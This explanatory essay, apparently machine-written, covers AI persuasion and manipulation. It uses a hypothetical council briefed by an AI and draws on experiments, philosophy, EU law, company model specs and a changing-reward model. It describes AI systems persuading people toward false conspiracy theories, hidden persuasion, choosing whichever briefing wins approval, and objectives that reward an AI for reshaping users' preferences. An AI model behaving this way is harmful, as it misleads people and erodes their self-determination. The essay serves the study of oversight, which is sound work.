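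Warnings may matter more for political opinions. *Just the Facts* found no clear difference when people knew that the AI was meant to change their minds. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used 60 British policy issues, found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation also gave people some protection. One possible reason is that a speaker's aims don't affect the strength of evidence against a false claim, while a case for a policy depends more on what the speaker leaves out.

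### How much accuracy protects people

If AI persuades people largely by citing facts, it matters whether facts persuade people more easily of true claims than of false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, in which an AI argued either for or against the theory.

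GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was about equally good at raising and lowering people's belief in a conspiracy theory when it was free to lie. It raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. In the next experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but raised it by only 4.6. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 23% to 6%.

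An accuracy rule therefore gave the truth a large advantage, but the AI still moved people towards theories that were nearly all false, using claims that were mostly not false. The rule would probably help the council less with its view of childhood, because plenty of true claims support each view.

Corrections worked well too. When a second conversation rebutted GPT-4o's false claims, people's belief dropped by 15.4 points and ended up 3.2 points below where it had started. This overshoot illustrates that a correction is also a persuasive conversation. The correction also depended on someone knowing which claims were false.

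### Political attitudes and how long changes last

Large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that selecting among replies makes AI more persuasive, and also compared methods of persuasion. Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. This suggests that much of the change in opinion came from changed beliefs rather than changed values, but the experiments didn't measure the two separately.

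A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Corrections to factual beliefs may last longer. Landes and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly after two months.

People in experiments like these are certain to hear the AI's case, but in everyday use they may not. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. Those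 shifts amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month.

The hidden arguments came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people who used the persuading chatbot never encountered one. In a formal briefing, every council member hears the whole case, so the open conversation is the better guide for a council.

In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced account. The favourable view moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further in favour of social media than the balanced account did, and a gap of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This comparison is more useful for oversight than one with an unrelated chat, because both groups had thought about the same subject.

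### When the AI isn't trying to persuade

Almost all of these experiments used an AI instructed to change people's minds, so they provide little evidence about an AI instructed only to explain. *Just the Facts* is one exception. It tested an AI instructed to inform and found it about as effective as one instructed to persuade. But the informing AI still gave counterarguments to the participant's theory, and the experiment measured beliefs about what had happened, not values.

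*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring values. The researchers had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which was not told to take a side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

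Readers of the AI's summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia. When the researchers deliberately gave the AI's summaries a liberal slant, the average was 3.67, so the ordinary summaries had about half the effect of the slanted ones. In AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, the study's senior author, Daniel Karell, calls the effects modest but says they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts.

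The study didn't test whether they do. It covered two events and one model, and it doesn't report participants' opinions before the reading or any follow-up. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary AI summaries had no significant effect in any group. Wikipedia isn't a perfectly neutral standard either, so the result shows that two accurate accounts can lead to different opinions, but not which one distorts.

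None of these experiments combines an honest AI that isn't trying to persuade, a measure of values separate from beliefs, and a follow-up some weeks later. A designer of oversight would most want evidence from an experiment with all three.

### A three-arm test for the council

The council could get some of that evidence before it votes. Its nine members are too few for an experiment, and they can hear the plan for the first time only once, so 300 residents stand in for them. The testers randomly assign 100 residents to hear no briefing, 100 to hear the AI's briefing, and 100 to hear an independent briefing on the same facts.

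*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports similar experiments on people who believed conspiracy theories about two recent events, the first attempt on Donald Trump's life and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The experiments compared a debunking conversation, a fixed list of information and an unrelated conversation. The debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated one and about 6 points more than the list, so the list alone had very little effect.

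Suppose that 50% of the residents approve of the tutoring plan with no briefing, 80% after the AI's briefing, and 55% after the independent one. The uncertainty in the gap between two groups of size n, with approval rates p₁ and p₂, is:

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

For the two briefings, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 100], or about 6.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, about 12.5 points either way.

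| Comparison | Gap in approval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI's briefing against none | 30 points | 17 to 43 |
| AI's briefing against the independent one | 25 points | 12 to 38 |
| Independent briefing against none | 5 points | −9 to 19 |

The first two gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The true value of the third could easily be zero or negative. The testers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five points.

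These intervals also assume that people answer independently. If residents hear the briefings in groups of nine and discuss them, their answers will be correlated, as the AI judges' errors were in Kohli's experiment. With a correlation of 0.2, each group of 100 would provide only about as much information as 38 independent people, and the interval for the 25-point gap would widen to roughly 5 to 45 points.

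The 25-point gap shows that something in the AI's briefing besides the shared facts won approval, but not what it was. The AI may have explained the facts more clearly, stressed the favourable ones, or benefited from people's trust in AI. It may also have changed what people value. The gap also doesn't show that the extra approvals were mistakes, since the independent briefing may have been dull or slanted against the plan. Using several independent briefings by different authors would make it less likely that a dull or slanted briefing explains the gap.

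The questions about described outcomes can help distinguish a change in values from a change in forecasts. Suppose the testers tell everyone exactly what to assume about learning and classrooms, and 70% of the AI's group still favour the plan, compared with 52% of the independent group. Different forecasts about learning and classrooms can't explain that 18-point gap, so a change in values becomes much more plausible. If the two groups give the same answers, the AI's briefing probably changed people's forecasts, which the council can ask other experts to check. A fourth group that hears only the AI's recommendation would show how much of the approval is deference.

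Ratings from before the briefings would show how many people switched in each direction, which the percentages alone can't show. A rise from 50% to 80% could mean that 30 people in the group switched to yes, or that 40 did while 10 switched to no. A follow-up some weeks later would show which changes lasted, though good teaching and skilful manipulation can both have lasting effects.

The results apply only to the kind of briefing the testers used. If the AI will choose the best of ten drafts for the real council, or adapt its explanation to each member, it should do the same for the residents. Otherwise the test will probably underestimate its influence.

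## Telling education from manipulation

If the test on residents shows that the AI's briefing changes what people value, the council has to decide whether the briefing taught the former teacher something or manipulated her. Manipulation is influence that gets around or exploits a person's judgment. A value change is legitimate if it came about in a way that gives the new values authority, so that a vote based on them counts. Both definitions concern how the change happened, so two people who disagree about the tutoring plan could still agree that the AI manipulated the teacher into supporting it.

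It is hard to work out which kinds of influence get around a person's judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) groups most accounts under three ideas: manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people or pressures them. Each idea leaves out clear cases. For instance, defining manipulation as trickery leaves out nagging, and defining it as pressure leaves out misdirection. But the accounts suggest tests that a council could apply to a briefing.

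### Truthfulness

The simplest test is whether the AI told the truth. The council's briefing passes, but so does the valet's pile of genuine family photographs. Even the wording of a single fact can sway a decision. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says 90% of patients survive it than if she says 10% die.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a stricter standard in 1996. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. An AI could therefore manipulate the council by using true statements to make it dwell on a side issue.

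To judge whether the briefing said too much about children's curiosity and too little about their classmates, you need a view of how much each matters to a childhood, and that view is what the teacher changed.

Whether an influence is manipulative also depends on whose ideals apply. Noggle then held that they are the influencer's own. By that standard, an AI with a sincere bias never manipulates anyone, because the views it spreads match its own ideals. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which would identify the biased AI as manipulative, but only if someone knows the right view of childhood.

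### Openness about aims

Other accounts define manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe it as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Alan Strudler offers a testable version, in which manipulation is influence that works only because the person doesn't know how it works.

The council could try this by having the testers tell half of the residents, after the briefing, how the AI had chosen its points, for example that it opened with curiosity because this tends to win over former teachers. If approval in that half fell to the level that the independent briefing produced, much of the AI's advantage would have depended on people not knowing how it chose its points. Disclosure has weakened persuasion in experiments on British policy issues, so a fall is quite possible.

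Even if approval held up, the briefing might still be manipulative, because manipulation can be open. A teenager who nags for a new phone is open about both the aim and the method, and people who are being guilt-tripped often know exactly what the other person wants. An AI that brought the same plan back to the council every week until the members gave in would be just as open.

### Appeal to reasons

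The difference may be whether the AI gave the members reasons. A guilt trip works partly through the victim's own thinking, so it would be too lenient to condemn only influence that bypasses reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. But not every appeal to feeling is manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs can move people who already know the facts, and few would call the pictures manipulative for that reason alone.

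In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator picks a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. He rejects the view that manipulation is trickery.

This definition fits the AI with ten true explanations well. If it sends whichever one is most likely to win approval, it is negligent in Klenk's sense, even if that explanation happens to contain an excellent reason. Two AIs could give the council the same briefing word for word, one because it was the clearest account of the evidence and the other because it did best in trials. Only the second would have manipulated the council. An auditor couldn't tell from the transcripts which AI had done so, and would need to know how each AI chose its briefing and what its developers rewarded in training.

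A defender of the second AI might reply that every briefing has to open with something, so some influence is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a man on a crowded train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival job candidate out of the door to make the rival late for the interview.

Klenk's account is less helpful in the former teacher's case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts persuasion as rational only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. The engineer can scrutinize trial results, but the teacher heard that childhood is a time for following one's curiosity. She can scrutinize that claim only by using her sense of what matters, which the briefing may already have changed.

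### Better understanding

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong argued that no method of explanation distinguishes an honest helper from a manipulator. He imagined an explainer who has the best possible intentions and knows much more than the listener. To get an important point across, the explainer will simplify, leave out details (some arguably relevant), stress whatever helps and play down whatever would only confuse. A clever manipulator does all of this too. Requiring the whole truth doesn't solve the problem, because the order of the facts can also steer the listener.

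Armstrong concluded that the only remaining difference between education and manipulation is whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. He saw two problems with using that as a test. Understanding is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for improving it has a reason to aim for a particular state of mind in its listener, which is uncomfortably close to manipulation.

Someone replying to Armstrong showed that better understanding can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a person expects one option to be worth 1 and another to be worth 2, but their true values are 1/2 and 2/3. She is too optimistic about both, but ranks them correctly. If someone then shows her enough accurate data about the second option only, she will lower her estimate of it to about 2/3, still expect 1 from the first, and switch to the first, which is worse.

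| What she has seen | Her estimate for option 1 | Her estimate for option 2 | Her choice | What she really gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | Option 2 | 2/3 |
| Data on option 2 | 1 | About 2/3 | Option 1 | 1/2 |
| Data on both | About 1/2 | About 2/3 | Option 2 | 2/3 |

It doesn't take much data. In the example, her uncertainty about each payoff has a variance of 1. If single observations have the same variance and average out at the true payoff, her estimate for option 2 after n of them is (2 + 2n/3) ÷ (n + 1), which falls below 1 at the fourth observation. Three similar observations of option 1 would then make her right again.

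Suppose option 1 is the tutoring plan and option 2 is ordinary schooling. A truthful briefing about the failings of ordinary schools would give the members a more accurate picture of education than they had before, but it would also lead them to vote for the tutoring plan, which is the worse option.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that the AI should share whichever facts are worth most to the listener, given her own beliefs and goals. By that measure the data on option 2 look harmless because, judged by her prior beliefs, free information never has a negative expected value if she reasons correctly. But an AI that knows the true payoffs can foresee that the data will leave her worse off by 1/6.

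The same participant doubted that understanding is so hard to measure, since teachers seem to manage it. The council could borrow their methods and have an examiner ask each member to make the best case against the plan, or to predict what would happen to a shy child under each system. Questions about both options would reveal what members hadn't learned from the one-sided briefing.

Armstrong answered that some groups, especially religious ones, regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He wrote that, in practice, as people understand more, they also tend to become more individualistic and less respectful of tradition. He mostly welcomes those changes, but they are changes in values, and he could see why others might object. Even if an exam showed that the former teacher understands both kinds of schooling very well, it couldn't show that she was right to start caring less about the shared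 classroom.

### Approval before and after

Another approach is to let the person decide which influences are acceptable. The political theorist Robert Goodin would ask whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the person's presumed will. Before the briefing, the former teacher would probably have refused anything she knew would make her care less about the shared classroom. By that standard, the AI should not have influenced her. But a prejudiced person might also refuse an education that would cure the prejudice.

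She could instead approve the method and leave the result open, for example by agreeing to hear the best case for each kind of schooling. That is much more reasonable, but it works better for one meeting than for a long series of them. A peaceful man might accept a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer, and each pill would make him a little readier to take the next on the same terms. He could approve every step in advance and still become someone he would never have agreed to become. A council that receives a new briefing every year for fifty years could change in the same way.

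Approval in hindsight is much weaker evidence. Byrnes (2026) points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that a brainwashed person is by definition happy about the brainwashing afterwards. The teacher's satisfaction with her new view shows that the change took hold, which the council already knew.

Regret is more informative. If the testers explain to her a month later how the AI chose its briefing, and she feels it used her, the influence has failed even by the values it produced. If she doesn't mind, they have learned very little.

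### Who directed the change

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. She bases legitimacy on the part people play in changing their own values, and compares three people who come to love jazz.

Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something. He listens attentively for weeks and gradually comes to hear what a friend hears in the music. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like his proleptic, meaning they rest on a value he can't yet fully grasp. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Finley is indifferent to jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts recommending one jazz video after another.

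Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, although both end up with the same harmless taste. She looks at how much each person determined the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley's case is in between. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the algorithm served a company's interests.

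The former teacher is most like Finley. She came to judge a plan, not to rethink childhood, and the AI decided what she would think about and in what order. Her case would be closer to Daniel's if the AI had told her at the start that the plan raised a question about what childhood is for, and asked whether she wanted to explore it. She could then have chosen whom to hear, spent a few weeks visiting classrooms and tutoring centres, and gone back to any argument that bothered her. Most of those choices would leave a record, so this test is easier to audit than one that depends on the AI's motives.

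Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point and doesn't think it covers everything. One critic compared some value changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where you may be glad to reach the other side but stopping in the middle is dangerous. Ammann granted that her criterion would rule out some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button, but she thinks giving up the criterion would risk something much worse.

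A more serious problem is that people can make every choice themselves and still end up where someone else leads them. In the story of the superintelligent messiah, people asked for every improvement to their virtual world. An AI that supplies the options, the guides and the reading list can steer even a very active learner, so the teacher would also need sources that the AI hadn't picked.

### Does the distinction depend on free will?

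Byrnes doubts that any of these tests can work in principle, because he thinks the distinction between counsel and manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of the mind. People intuitively treat a person's will as a source of action that has no causes of its own. When Ahmed presses a button for his own reasons, we trace the press to his will and look no further for a cause. If he presses it because Bob lied about what it does, we trace the press to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated him.

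But Ahmed's reasons have causes too, such as his upbringing, his biology and what someone told him at breakfast. Byrnes argues that the better you can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice really came from them. He adds that people tend to say "counsel" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't.

He worries about what this means for a very capable AI that wants some outcome and also wants not to manipulate anyone. As its model of people improved, its idea of manipulation would constrain it less and less. It could gradually shift people's norms towards the outcome it wanted, while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

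Byrnes has looked for a better definition and found none that solves his problem. One candidate defines an agent as something whose goals are easier to predict than the steps it takes to reach them. But a man whom an AI has brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible still meets that definition if he pursues them ingeniously. Another proposal is an AI that doesn't care what its listener concludes, but Byrnes objects that it would explain things badly.

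The researcher John Wentworth replied that a workable concept probably exists, even if nobody can state it yet. He thinks general intelligence breaks problems into smaller ones and assigns each to a part of itself. If those parts overwrote one another's goals whenever it helped with their own tasks, the system would never solve anything complicated. He concluded that any AI that works must have some way for its parts to influence one another without manipulation. Wentworth called this argument frustratingly non-constructive because it doesn't show how the parts do this.

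Byrnes answered that the brain doesn't have such separate parts. Someone who needs to dry a sweater before going out doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer, because the wish to look nice stays at the back of their mind. But a further reply pointed out that people sometimes get so absorbed in a smaller task that they forget what it was for, so this protection isn't perfect.

Wentworth's argument applies best where goals are already settled. A part of a mind whose job is to dry a sweater can tell when something has pulled it away from that job. The council members are still working out what they want for children, so they have no fixed goal to measure interference against. Even if Wentworth is right about AI systems, his concept might not cover the former teacher.

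Byrnes wants something precise enough to build into the motives of an AI that may far surpass its makers. Overseers who audit a briefing need less precision. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation has no strict definition, only a cluster of features that can be present to different degrees, such as exploiting a weakness, hiding the method and departing from what people expect in the situation. Armstrong similarly sees no boundary between explanation and manipulation, but he distinguishes explanation from extreme manipulation, so he thinks banning particular practices could help, especially while an AI's abilities are limited.

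### If all values come from outside

The council might ask why any of this matters, since its members got their values from parents, schools and neighbours. Nobody chose those influences in advance, and few people could list them. If values were illegitimate because they came from outside, nobody's values would be legitimate.

Outside influence isn't objectionable in itself, but AI can change how it works, partly because many people can be influenced by the same AI. Suppose 10,000 teachers each shift their pupils' view of some question by 5 points on a 100-point scale, in unrelated directions. The shifts largely cancel out, and the average view across all pupils typically moves by about 5 ÷ √10,000, or 0.05 points. If a single AI with one teacher's bias teaches all those pupils, the average moves by the full 5 points.

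Mistakes are also harder to notice when everyone learns from the same source. A pupil with an eccentric teacher will eventually meet people who had different teachers, but if everyone learned from the same AI, nobody would be left to find what it taught odd.

Even small effects on each person can matter at scale. A shift too small to notice in a single council could decide a national election, and an AI's briefing can be copied for another thousand councils with almost no effort.

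AI can also target its influence much more precisely. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulation tailored to an individual as especially troubling. A textbook gives every pupil the same account, so parents and critics can read it and object. An AI could tell the engineer about trial results and the former teacher about curiosity, and each might assume that the other had heard the same case. The council can limit this with little effort by giving every member all the briefings.

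Human institutions have some of these features too. A national curriculum teaches many people from a single source, and advertisers target individuals. Societies have responded with rival schools, opposition parties and consumer law, so influence being common is no reason to leave it unchecked.

### Blocking change is also a harm

The easy way to avoid manipulating people would be to leave their values unchanged, and some researchers have suggested penalizing an AI for any change to them, at least as a stopgap. Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change is itself a harm. Most people would call a society authoritarian if it stopped its members from discovering new things to care about. She also draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have so often been wrong about what is good.

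An AI can unintentionally keep people's values from changing. Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse, in which putting a value into an explicit measure narrows what people notice. A school that judges pupils by their grade averages will pay less attention to wisdom or curiosity, so it has fewer chances to learn that the averages miss something. An AI that screens job applications would worsen this narrowing, because it applies the employer's existing criteria more thoroughly than a person would. A human screener might notice an unusual candidate and realize that the criteria were wrong.

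If the council told its AI to judge every plan by reading scores, the members' values would be safe from persuasion, but the members would be less likely to learn what else they want from a school. If the AI were not allowed to change the former teacher's values at all, it might have to withhold true accounts of lonely or bullied children in ordinary classrooms, because those accounts could change how much she values the classroom.

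### Comparing AI with a deliberative poll

Without an agreed definition, overseers can compare an AI's influence with that of a process most people consider fair. One candidate is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens and then give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the same questions again.

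*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking with an AI moves people's opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls do. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six AI models and one of 12 topics, covering 65 proposals in total on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. About three quarters discussed their topic with the AI, for ten minutes on average, while the rest chatted with it about travel. The researchers then compared the average change in opinion on each proposal with the change in four earlier deliberative polls, which had 2,460 participants in total.

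Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant both for proposals about chatbots and for those about other policies. It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, so chatbot use alone doesn't explain it.

But the AI conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. On average across the proposals, the polls had narrowed the gap between them by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations the gap was 0.03 points wider, which could easily be chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they can't confirm it from their experiment.

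They also found that the six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views, although people rated the models quite differently. The researchers find this reassuring because it suggests that no single company's model has unusual influence. It is less reassuring for anyone worried that the influence has a common source, since a council that consulted all six models might be pushed in much the same way by each.

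The comparison has limits as a test for manipulation. The people who write the balanced materials for a deliberative poll have views of their own. An AI might also have information that the poll's participants lacked, and so be right to move people the other way. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the same researchers, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, warn that a model could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, for instance by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. They advise against training models to score well on the benchmark.

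An honest, open and very persuasive briefing could do well on the benchmark. Suppose a deliberative poll of residents raised approval of the tutoring plan from 50% to 55%, and the AI's briefing raised it from 50% to 80%. Comparing only the directions of the two shifts would reveal no problem, although the AI moved opinion six times as far. The council should also compare their sizes. It should ask both groups about described outcomes too, because the benchmark measures support for policies and not the values behind that support.

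### Rules in force

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to distinguish education from manipulation before philosophers agreed on how to do it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. It applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

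Because of the words "or the effect", the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. A regulator therefore needn't prove what an AI or its developer was trying to do. But all the ban's conditions must be met, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. The ban doesn't cover a manipulative technique that does little harm, or a harmful decision that people reached without manipulation.

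The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as the system is open about its objectives and leaves people free to decide. The guidelines aren't binding. Authoritative interpretation rests with the EU's Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

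Under these rules, an honest and open briefing would probably be lawful however persuasive it was. The fifty-year plan could do widespread, hard-to-reverse harm, but the rules cover that harm only if the AI used a prohibited technique. The harder case is an AI that learned, through training for approval, to exploit a bias the members don't notice. The ban might then apply even though the developer never wanted the AI to exploit anyone.

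Companies' own rules can be stricter, because they can apply even where there is no significant harm. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Claude may influence people, including those who oversee it, only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It should suspect manipulation if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or if it expects the person to be upset on finding out.

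A similar distinction from computer security came up in a reply to Armstrong. A system can block only what is on a list of threats, or allow only what is on a list of safe things, and the second is usually more secure. Article 5 lists what AI must not do, whereas Anthropic's rule on manipulation starts from what Claude may do, so Anthropic's rule leaves less room for a technique nobody has thought of yet.

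The council's briefing would comply with the rule on manipulation if its arguments were sound and its emphasis fair. It could still fail to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions, which is a separate aim. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people at once. A briefing that made only the case for the plan would not be balanced. However, the company's honesty rules allow Claude to write a persuasive essay on request, so the council should ask for an assessment of both kinds of schooling rather than the case for one.

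OpenAI has a similar public document, the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI wanted its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a revision in October 2026 reorganized the document around five values, including human agency as well as honesty and transparency.

Company rules state what developers are aiming for, and a model may not live up to them. The rules also rely on the model's judgment in difficult cases. Anthropic acknowledges that telling manipulation from respectful influence can be ethically complicated, and asks Claude to use its understanding of human ethics to find the line. An AI with a slight, sincere bias about childhood would consider its emphasis fair and be willing to disclose it. It could follow the rules as it understood them and still leave the former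 teacher with a view she wouldn't have reached from a different, equally honest briefing.

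## Choosing which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve

Overseers may never know whether the briefing taught the former teacher something or manipulated her, but the AI's designers still have to give it a goal. It could serve the values she held before the briefing or the ones she holds now. Developers usually avoid this choice by representing a person's preferences with a single fixed reward function.

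Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They begin with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. In another version, the assistant's training rewards Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with a result that might have horrified her at the start.

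### A model of people who change

Researchers often use a Markov decision process (MDP) to describe an AI that acts over time. At each step the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function scores the step. The AI needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gets the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon.

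In a dynamic reward MDP, the person has a changeable state of mind as well, written θ. It covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the states of mind the person could be in
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns state s and mind θ into s′ and θ′
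- R(s, a, s′; θ), the score that the person gives a step when their state of mind is θ

An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and the same step can have different scores depending on which θ is used. The former teacher scores the loss of the shared classroom at −8 with her old θ and −2 with her new one.

The engineer's θ changes too, because the trial results changed his forecast. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in belief alone generally shouldn't count as a change in reward function. But current methods for learning reward functions from people's feedback mix beliefs, moods and preferences. Even if designers modelled beliefs separately, they would have to score the AI using accurate beliefs rather than the person's own, or the AI could raise its score by misleading people.

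The framework also gives exact meanings to three ideas:

- A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.
- A policy *influences* the person if it changes how their state of mind is likely to develop, compared with an AI that does nothing.
- An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person.

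Influence in this sense includes good teaching. It also includes accidental side effects, so an AI can have an incentive to influence people without intending to.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions like this:

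| Bob's state of mind | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Bob's preferences in each state of mind also apply to times when he is in the other. In his natural state, he wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, while as a believer he wants to see them always, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best by both reward functions, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. To decide what the AI should do, designers have to choose an objective that specifies which θ's reward function to use for scoring each step.

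### Real-time reward

One option is to score each step by the person's state of mind at that step, θₜ, and add up the results:

real-time reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

This seems fair, since the person living through each moment gets to judge it. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error to collect reward) come close to this objective. Their reward is usually clicks or other engagement, which people provide in whatever state of mind they are in.

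If the AI does nothing for H steps, Bob's total is 10H. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, he scores the first step at −100 and each later one at +100, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. Inaction has the higher total over two steps, 20 to 0, but influence is ahead over three steps, 100 to 30, and its lead grows with each further step. Influence has the higher total whenever 90H is greater than 200, which is true for every horizon longer than two steps.

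A stronger objection from Bob would only delay this. If he scored the first step at −1,000, influence would win from the thirteenth step.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add up a person's scores over time and compare the scores of different selves on one scale, and both assumptions are contested. The original Bob could also make his objection grow with the horizon so that it always outweighs the later gains. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep escalating indefinitely.

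Real-time reward can even favour influence that a person opposes both before and after it changes them. Suppose someone scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the AI influences them, then scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20 afterwards. They prefer inaction by 5 points both times. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI gains because its influence makes them score everything higher.

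Carroll and colleagues prove a result about long horizons for cases with two possible states of mind, actions whose results are certain, and irreversible influence. If the person's long-run average score per step is higher after influence than the best average the AI could achieve without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward will influence the person. Any reward lost in changing the person is lost only once, so its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, while the advantage per step doesn't shrink. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he can change back, but the direct calculation leads to the same result.

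*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) had already warned that systems trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy.

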